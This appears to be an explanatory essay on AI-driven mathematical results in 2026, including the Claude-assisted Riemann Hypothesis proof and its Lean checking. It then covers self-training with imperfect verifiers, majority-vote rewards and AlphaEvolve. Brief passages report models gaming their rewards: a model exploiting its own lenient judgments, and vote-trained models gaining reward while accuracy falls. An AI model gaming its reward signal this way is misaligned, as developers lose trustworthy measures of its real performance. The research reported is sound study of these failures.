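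Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems that vary enormously in difficulty, which gave AI systems a larger target. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 found a proof for problem 728, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. Google researchers then ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. They ended up with 13 answers, of which five were apparently new and eight were already in the literature. According to Understanding AI, a language model first solved a fairly famous problem on May 20, when OpenAI announced that it had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

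Progress was just as fast on problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude did not solve it, but it did find a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians then studied the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result the first major advance by AI on the distribution of primes, but said it brought the hypothesis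 no closer to being resolved.

The next result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth flows always stay smooth, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. In September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, showed that certain fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force, which the Clay Institute's official statement allows. OpenAI's Lean code did not fully match its paper. Buckmaster held back one result because nobody had verified it in Lean yet. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) presents this as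 a sign that the way mathematicians publish is changing. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

OpenAI released hundreds more results on October 6. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) gives the number of manuscripts. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

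### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays about as close to its expected value as it can.

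#### What Alpöge and Claude supplied

As a student, Alpöge planned to take on the problem decades later, and he tried to become familiar with every tool that he might recognize in it. His timeline begins on October 6, and Zvi identifies its first entry with OpenAI's announcement that day. Alpöge had noticed that one argument in OpenAI's published results was a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969. One company's AI thus seems to have supplied the starting point for another's.

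Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound the number of points on a curve, he built an auxiliary function with a zero of high order at each point, as *x*³ has a triple zero at 0. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros counted with multiplicity, so if each point counts *m* times, there can be at most *d*/*m* points. Mathematicians test for multiple zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

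Alpöge found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified case and then guided the work toward the full problem. Claude did much of the rest. A chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, substitutes for multiplicity. Each lift replaces one additional order of vanishing. Claude's suggestion that most impressed Alpöge was to use a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over prime powers up to *X*.

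Alpöge credits Claude with outpacing him near the end and admits that he has little mastery of the branch of number theory it used there. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many in the field see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines find what neither could alone. This account of who did what comes from Alpöge himself, who announced the proof the day after his employer's stock market debut. As an employee, he had an interest in flattering Claude, but he still described several decisive choices as his own. The proof is therefore weak evidence that Claude could have chosen the route unaided.

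#### How people certified the proof

Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge's claimed proof was easier to assess because Mathlib had a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). Alpöge's theorem matched this statement in checks by two independent comparison tools, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*.

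In one of the fullest checks, recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then rechecked everything with Lean's own proof checker and ran the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems through a second checker, nanoda. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, which is why the second checker matters. Mint reports that two other checkers used on the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

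The Clay Institute's prize takes longer because its conditions include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*).

#### What remains not understood

Alpöge published no paper. He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets reported that number as fact, but he later said it was a joke. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage". ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one file contained a comment and that the final argument took up just 6.6 percent of the code. The rest developed the mathematics that the argument relied on.

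On November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude replaced the 17 million lines with about 76,000 that prove the same five theorems. Volunteers who tried deleting unused code had cut only about 8 percent, and their version never compiled. Sernau's team unfolded the nested definitions into one long argument, removed the redundant parts and folded it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and according to ITHome no mathematician had read it through. Lean made such a rewrite safe because it could check that the new version proved the same theorems, even if nobody understood either version.

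Explanations have come more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, written largely with AI help. No independent person had fully reviewed either by the end of November.

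On December 2 Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, written with ChatGPT's assistance, that isolates the logic of the last step. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that she considers a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). A zero off the line would make the sum swing above a fixed bound, so if the sum stays below that bound, no such zero exists. Mathematicians can now follow why this inequality implies the hypothesis, but the only complete proof of the inequality is in Lean.

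### Whether "theorem provers" is the right reference class

Lean did different jobs in these results, and in several cases the public record leaves its part in the discovery unclear.

| Date | Result | Found by | Lean's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal score at the olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Guided AlphaProof's search |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the olympiad | General language models | None |
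| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the olympiad | Aristotle | Guided the search |
| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 | Certified the proof afterwards |
| February 2026 | First Proof | Language models | None in the grading |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's language model | Unclear |
| August 2026 | New result on zeta zeros | Claude | Certified the result afterwards |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | None, since a program compares final answers |
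| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI's agents | Accompanied the paper, with an unclear part in the discovery |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of manuscripts | OpenAI's unreleased model | Certified many of them, with an unclear part in the discovery |
| November 2026 | Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Certified the proof and may have guided the later steps |

The Riemann entry rests partly on inference. Alpöge attributes the discovery to analogies and test cases, a very different method from AlphaProof's tree search. But Lean's error messages may also have helped by exposing gaps before the argument was complete. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines, when the job had been expected to take years. At that rate, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines would take about two weeks,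 yet Alpöge announced the proof only five days after his discovery on November 15. Unless the agents worked almost three times as fast, they were formalizing parts of the argument while others were still missing.

Specialized provers thus account for little of the recent record. The reference class is better described as general language models working on mathematics, with people choosing many of the problems and an exact check available when needed. This brings mathematics closer to AI research in two ways. The same models write code and run experiments, and they found many of these mathematical results without a formal check of each step. It also weakens the forecast's first premise, that automated proving advanced because software could check attempts easily. Such checks may still have mattered during training, but companies publish too little about this for outsiders to tell how much.

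### Objections from mathematicians and others

A list of solved problems can mislead if AI systems succeed only on the problems that happen to suit them. Aletheia produced 13 answers from 700 Erdős problems, a record that would look much stronger without the failures. The published counts for OpenAI's October release don't include a comparable total of problems attempted. Yudkowsky thinks it was reasonable to object on these grounds until November, but not for the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem (quoted by Zvi). Nobody chose it afterwards for being easy, but one success doesn't show how often systems fail on problems of similar standing, and Claude itself had failed on this one in August.

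Failed attempts also use fewer resources in mathematics than they would in AI research. A prover can discard a thousand bad proofs and lose only the computing that produced them, whereas testing a thousand bad training methods takes a thousand training runs.

Other critics accept the results but question their value. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many mathematicians doubt how useful a proof is if nobody can fully understand it. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao has said that mathematicians learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof and compared the method to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. He sees solving problems as only one aim of mathematics. The same article recalls a 1994 essay in which William Thurston,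 another Fields medalist, measured success by whether mathematicians help people to think more clearly, not by whether they meet a quota of theorems.

This objection has less force for the automation of AI research, where a company can profit from a faster training method that nobody can explain. It would matter if progress depended on human understanding, since a field full of unexplained results would then eventually run out of good directions. The one early sign to the contrary so far came on November 29, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, when the company Axiom Math said it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the new Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and that someone still has to check whether those axioms match the published theorems they cite.

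## Training on a model's own output, with and without a reliable check

AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs, after Lean had filtered out the wrong ones. In this method, called expert iteration, a model generates many attempts, trains on those that pass a check, and repeats the process. The name comes from a 2017 system that learned a board game by imitating its own slower, more careful search. The method isn't specific to mathematics, so models could practice AI research in the same way if the checks there are good enough.

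Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early version for language models. It needs a set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples of reasoning, and it runs as follows:

1. The current model attempts every question, writing out its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the attempts that got it wrong.
3. The original model trains on the attempts that remain.
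4. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, until its scores stop improving.

Zelikman and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6 to 72.5 percent. That was about the same as a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that had trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 3.1 to only 10.7 percent.

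The loop can only start if the model already solves some of the problems. GPT-2 was too weak to start it even on arithmetic. Progress also stops once the model fails on every remaining problem, because failed attempts provide no training data. Zelikman and colleagues partly got around this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and removing the hint before training. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by almost four percentage points.

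### How exact the check has to be

STaR's check looks only at the answer, so it also lets through bad reasoning that happens to end in the right place. A short calculation shows how much damage such errors do. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *f* the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts (false acceptances), and *r* the share of right attempts that it rejects (false rejections). Out of *N* attempts, *Np*(1 − *r*) are right and pass, while *N*(1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of right attempts among those kept is therefore

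*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right once in a hundred attempts and the check never rejects a correct attempt. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct. If the check accepts no wrong attempts, it keeps only those 100. If it accepts 1 percent of wrong attempts, it also keeps 99 wrong ones, and only about half of the new training data is correct. If it accepts 10 percent, it keeps 990 wrong ones, and the correct share falls to about 9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of difficulty, still with *r* = 0.

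| Share of attempts that are right | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

When a problem becomes ten times harder, the check must accept about a tenth as many wrong attempts to keep the data equally clean. A check that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, which are the ones that matter for discovering something new. False rejections do less harm. A check that never accepts a wrong attempt (*f* = 0) but rejects half of the right ones still leaves perfectly clean data, and the developer only has to generate twice as many attempts.

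CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model whose reasoning fails can still guess right about a fifth of the time. This gives the answer key an *f* of about 20 percent as a check on reasoning. If half of the model's reasoning is sound, 83 percent of what passes is sound, but if only 1 percent is sound, just 5 percent of what passes is. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they made the model's attempts more random to get more right answers. Many of the extra right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless.

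### Retraining without a check

If a developer leaves out step 2 and trains each model on everything the previous one wrote, the models get worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every *M* documents, and the next model trains on *M* documents sampled from the current one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/*M*)^*M*, or about 37 percent when *M* is large. A model that copies its training data perfectly cannot bring the fact back, so each generation loses more of the original variety.

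To test this on a language model, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in its training set, and the next generation was trained on these continuations, a dataset of the same size. With no original text kept, perplexity (which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text) rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Performance fell only slightly when they mixed a random 10 percent of the original text back in each time.

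Later work made the danger look more limited. Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the old data at each step, whereas developers can add new data to what they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier studies traced stability to the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept, and how the amount of training data changes between generations. AlphaProof met the second condition by keeping human-written proofs in its training data.

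Keeping real data in the training set preserves only what the first model could have learned. To improve on its source, a model needs new information, which in expert iteration comes from the check. If the check is biased, filtering with it can make collapse happen faster.

### When an imperfect check is enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how bad a filter can be before it stops helping. They studied a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and trains only on labels that another model produced and a check accepted. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if the error rate of the labels satisfies

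1 − *p* < 1 / (1 + *f* / (1 − *r*)),

and if the error rate is above that limit, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. Rearranging the condition gives *p*(1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*f*, which says that more than half of the accepted labels must be right. When 1 percent of the labels are right to begin with, *f* has to stay below about 1 percent.

The rule is so sharp because there are only two labels, so all mistakes on an item give the same wrong label. When there are many ways to be wrong, scattered mistakes can partly cancel out, and a near miss can still be useful. Feng and colleagues found a less sharp limit when they trained a network to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, counting an answer as right if it was within 1 percent of the truth. Their first network, trained on 200,000 exact examples, was right 20.2 percent of the time. A new network trained on 10 million of its unfiltered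 answers did worse than the first. When an exact check filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network began to beat the first once the check removed roughly half of the wrong answers, even though only about a third of the remaining training data was right.

The check had to come from outside the network because the network often produced a correct answer without rating it most probable. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60.4 percent of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2 percent of the time.

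A stronger model is not always a better filter either. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarize news articles and tried several ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries it chose worked only about as well as training on a random selection. The best method was to choose the summaries closest to ones written by professionals. The top eighth by this measure made better training data than the full set of professional summaries, but this filter only works where professionals have already done the same task.

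Reinforcement learning copes better than imitation with random errors in the check because it compares attempts with one another. Random false acceptances raise the scores of all wrong attempts equally and average out over many trials. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the check must accept right attempts more often than wrong ones (1 − *r* > *f*, where *r* is the share of right attempts rejected and *f* the share of wrong attempts accepted). This is a much weaker requirement than a clean set of accepted attempts. If the check meets it, errors mostly slow learning down, but if the check accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones, the model gets steadily worse. Tests on programming tasks with artificial errors matched this prediction.

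That averaging takes a long time on hard problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, and the check accepts 10 percent of wrong attempts. Only 8 percent of these groups of eight contain a correct attempt, while more than half contain a wrong one that was rewarded. Most of the updates are then noise, and the model may need far more attempts than is practical.

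*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured the effect of checking errors on programming tasks, with false acceptance and false rejection rates from 5 to 50 percent. The best score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5 percent, 0.869 with both at 30 percent, and 0.781 with both at 50 percent. At 50 percent the verdict is random, so the 0.781 must come from something other than the check, such as what the model could already do or a separate penalty for bad formatting. Compared with that baseline, a check with 30 percent error rates still gave most of the benefit of one with 5 percent. But nearly all the runs used the same random seed, and the scores suggest that these tasks were easy for the model. The formula predicts that errors matter least on easy tasks.

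But errors in real checks are rarely random. If a check always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, *f* is 100 percent for that kind, and extra attempts don't average the error out.

### Systems that invent their own problems

Even with an exact check, expert iteration eventually runs out of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, report that theorem provers trained this way soon plateau because correct proofs of the remaining theorems are too scarce. AlphaProof delayed the plateau with its millions of translated statements. Dong and Ma instead use a conjecturer that proposes variants of known theorems and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer learns to propose theorems that the prover can only just prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves.

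The check can also be less accurate if the problems are at the right level for the model. If a check accepts every correct attempt and 10 percent of incorrect ones, 91 percent of the accepted attempts are correct on problems that the model solves half of the time, but only 9 percent are correct on problems that it solves once in a hundred tries. A system that always works on problems of medium difficulty for it could therefore progress to much harder problems with a mediocre check, as long as the errors from one level do not carry over to the next. It would still need a good check to confirm that it had solved the hardest problem.

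Lean can confirm that a proof of an invented theorem is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that STP needed extra filters to remove artificially complicated conjectures, and that an earlier system, Minimo, came to produce longer conjectures rather than deeper ones. The paper models mathematics as a network in which two theorems are neighbors if any prover would be about equally likely to prove either. In this model, if every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially even if the conjecturer only moves at random from neighbor to neighbor.

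That guarantee covers only the number of theorems, not how interesting they are, so a prover could satisfy it by proving ever longer facts about arithmetic. Chen and Li propose favoring conjectures from which a wider range of new theorems can be proved in a few steps. An AI researcher that set its own questions would have the same problem, since it could run endless small variations on known experiments and get a valid result each time.

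*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies self-play to programming. A single language model both sets and solves three kinds of tasks. In deduction, it predicts a given program's output for a given input. In abduction, it finds an input that makes a given program produce a given output. In induction, it writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks each answer, so people don't have to supply problems or solutions. For deduction and abduction, the check is exact as long as the program behaves the same way every time. Induction leaves a specification gap, because a program can match every example and still differ from the intended one on other inputs.

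Other self-play systems have no outside check. In R-Zero, a model earns a reward for posing problems on which the solver's confidence is close to 50 percent. The solver then trains on its own most common answer, which may be wrong.

### Votes, confidence and model judges

R-Zero's solver uses majority voting, the most popular substitute for a reliable check. In the usual form, described in *SpeCal* (2026), the model answers a question several times, the most frequent answer is presumed correct, and every attempt that agrees with it earns a reward. The best-known version is TTRL. Related methods reward the model for being confident in its answer. All these methods are attractive because they need no answer key.

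*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that each full update with a majority vote multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor greater than 1. If a wrong answer starts at 40 percent and the right one at 30, repeated updates move the model toward giving the wrong answer every time. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions where the right answer was already the most common. Developers most need a check on problems that the model rarely solves, but when it solves a problem only once in a hundred tries, the right answer almost never wins the vote.

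Researchers trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on the correct answers and once with rewards based on the majority vote among the model's own answers. At first the votes worked as well as the correct answers or slightly better. Later the model trained on votes kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. The researchers tried many settings, but even with the most stable ones, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the model's confidence could cause other failures. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers shorter, since every extra word lowers the total, and rewarding low uncertainty at each word led the model to repeat itself.

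The model stayed stable over 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but always collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to habits that affect all answers, such as a preference for a certain format or number. Such a habit is rewarded on every problem, while knowledge about one problem is rewarded only on that problem, so shared habits grow faster when there are more problems. Removing the shared component from the training signal stopped the collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that better methods could let training on votes run longer before collapsing. *SpeCal* adjusts how strongly the model learns from each vote according to how reliable the vote seems. Neither method helps with a problem on which most of the answers are wrong in the same way.

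The early gains also do not prove that the reward carried any information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even random rewards helped some models. A study by He and colleagues trained a model on majority votes for 32 problems, chosen because those votes were almost always wrong. The model's scores on two sets of competition problems still improved. Presumably the training strengthened general habits that the model already had, such as working in a certain style. The effect also depends on the model. In the same study, a Llama model trained on majority votes collapsed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model lasted until about step 200. A new reward therefore needs testing on several families of models, with a random reward for comparison.

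Another substitute is a second model that judges the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that such judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while checkers based on fixed rules tend to reject right ones, for example when an answer has an unexpected form. By the formula above, accepting wrong solutions does more harm on hard problems than rejecting right ones.

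Judges do well when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes 168 cases in which OpenAI's model o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. o3 was right in 94 percent of them. This sample doesn't give o3's overall error rate, because it leaves out cases where both were wrong. For tasks with no reference answer, Aggarwal and colleagues first train a judge on checkable problems and then have it compare several answers. They report better results than with rule-based checks, but the method depends on the judge's skill carrying over to questions where nobody can easily confirm its verdicts.

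A model can also judge its own output during training. He and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After about 200 steps, the model began to exploit its own lenient verdicts, and the verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true score rose throughout. Checking the arithmetic in such a puzzle is far easier than finding the solution. Judging a research idea may be about as hard as having one, so this success is weak evidence that the method would work for research.

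### Code, run logs and papers

AI research produces a lot of code, which is easier to filter than its other products. Some faulty programs crash, and tests catch many of the remaining errors. The false acceptance rate depends on how thorough the tests are, so developers can lower it by writing more tests.

Run logs, the records of training experiments, provide a noisier filter. Suppose that 5 percent of proposed changes to a training method really help, and that a single experiment detects 80 percent of those but also passes 5 percent of the useless ones. Only 46 percent of the changes that pass are then real improvements. If the developer repeats the experiment on those changes with a new random seed, and the errors are independent, 93 percent of the changes that pass again are real improvements. The second round adds little compute because fewer than one in ten changes reach it. Repeating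 a small run still doesn't show whether an improvement holds at larger scale.

Logs could also be used to train a model to predict an experiment's result from its description, with a reward when the prediction matches the log. Failed runs would be as useful for this as successful ones. Logs record measurements, so they count as real data even if an AI system designed the experiment. He et al. argue that rewards for predicting existing text avoid the limits of voting, because the text does not depend on the model's own output. The same would be true of logged results. The main danger is that agents would run only certain kinds of experiments, leaving the model with little practice on the rest.

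Papers are much harder to filter than formal proofs. A program can rerun the attached code and compare the results with the reported numbers, but it cannot check whether the explanation is right or the question was worth asking. Those judgments need reviewers, whether people or models. If one in a hundred machine-written papers were worth learning from, and reviewers accepted all of these and a tenth of the rest, about nine in ten accepted papers would be bad training data.

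## Searching for algorithms whose quality can be computed exactly

For some problems in machine learning, a program can prove that a proposed algorithm is correct and count its steps, so evaluating it requires no reviewers or experiments. The best-known example is matrix multiplication. Most of the computation in neural networks consists of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), so a method that needs fewer steps could in principle reduce the computation required for almost all of AI.

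### Checking a faster way to multiply

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices *A* and *B* computes each of the four entries of the answer *C* as a sum of two products. For example, `c12` is `a11·b12 + a12·b22`. That makes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, set out in this form:

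```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)            p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6         c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                   c22 = p5 + p1 − p3 + p7
```

Anyone can check this by expanding the brackets. The sum `p1 + p2` equals `a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22`, and the two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct `c12`. An entry of *A* can be paired with an entry of *B* in 16 ways, and each pair has a coefficient in each of the four answers, so the full check compares 64 coefficients with their correct values. If all 64 match, the method works for every pair of matrices, so this check is as exact as Lean's. A method for 4 × 4 matrices has 4,096 coefficients, which a computer can compare in well under a second.

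Strassen's method also works on larger matrices. It never swaps the order of an *a* and a *b*, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, and using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the standard 64. With more levels of blocks, the number of multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^2.807 (the exponent is log₂ 7) instead of *n*³.

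Methods for multiplying matrices are easy to check but very hard to find. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications, and the record of 23 dates from 1976. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a reinforcement-learning system designed for this one task, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. The record for ordinary numbers remained 49.

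### Evolving programs

DeepMind's next systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, had language models write programs instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The user writes a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
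3. A language model proposes edits to the program.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs waste little computing.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a varied population of programs, not just the best one so far, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that leads to a record after a later edit. The loop resembles expert iteration, except that it adds successful attempts to later prompts instead of training the model on them.

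FunSearch could evolve only one Python function of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, and can use around 100 hours of computing to score one program. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution, removed the stronger model, or left the problem's context out of the prompt.

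For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for products like Strassen's, rather than writing them down directly. The program uses gradient descent, starting from random numbers and adjusting them until the coefficients nearly match. The evaluator then rounds every number to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that the match must be exact. A program scores higher if it uses fewer multiplications or succeeds from more random starting points, so AlphaEvolve can reward small improvements in the program even though each finished method is either right or wrong.

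After 15 rounds of edits, the program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, but they note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those methods do not extend to larger matrices. Dumas and colleagues add that someone had announced a similar complex-valued result earlier. They also converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions.

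### Proved and measured results

AlphaEvolve's results rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Problem | Improvement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 complex matrices | From 49 to 48 multiplications | Proof, by comparing coefficients |
| 3 × 4 times 4 × 7 matrices | From 66 to 63 multiplications | Proof, by comparing coefficients |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | From at least 592 to at least 593 | Proof, by computing distances |
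| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924 | Proof, by evaluating a formula |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Fewer bits | Verification that the circuit's function is unchanged |
| Scheduling in Google's data centers | 0.7 percent of computing recovered | Measurement, in a simulator and then in use |

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. The problems all suited automatic evaluation, and many of the answers it only matched may already be the best possible.

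The value of the scheduling result could not be proved, because it depends on the jobs Google runs. A job needs both processor time and memory, so a machine that runs out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks machines by how much of each would be left over. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that were not used in the search. The formula could not cause an invalid assignment, since it ranks only machines that the existing scheduler has already found suitable. After deployment, measurements across Google's data centers agreed with the simulator. By May 2025 the formula had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

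Later claims are harder to assess. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, where people had needed months, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These are a developer's summaries of a product it now sells. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview for Google Cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. The announcement doesn't give the number of projects in which AlphaEvolve failed.

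### Training on a single problem

During a search, AlphaEvolve changes its language models' prompts but not their weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model while it works on the problem. AlphaProof's test-time training needs variants of the problem because a failed proof of the original earns no reward, but TTT-Discover can train on the original because its scores distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

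Each run has 50 steps. At each step, TTT-Discover picks eight earlier solutions, has the model try to improve each one 64 times, scores all 512 attempts and updates the model. To pick the solutions, it adapts the AlphaZero formula, which AlphaProof also adapts, by replacing the average result from each solution with the best one found.

The update also favors the best attempts, because a discovery needs only one excellent answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximizes the average reward, which suits a model that people will use many times. TTT-Discover weights an attempt with reward *R* in proportion to *e*^(*βR*), so a larger *β* favors the best attempts more strongly. If three attempts earn a reward of 1 and a fourth earns 2, the fourth gets 87 percent of the total weight with *β* = 3, compared with 40 percent if the weights were proportional to the rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues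 adjust *β* during the run because a large value makes early training unstable.

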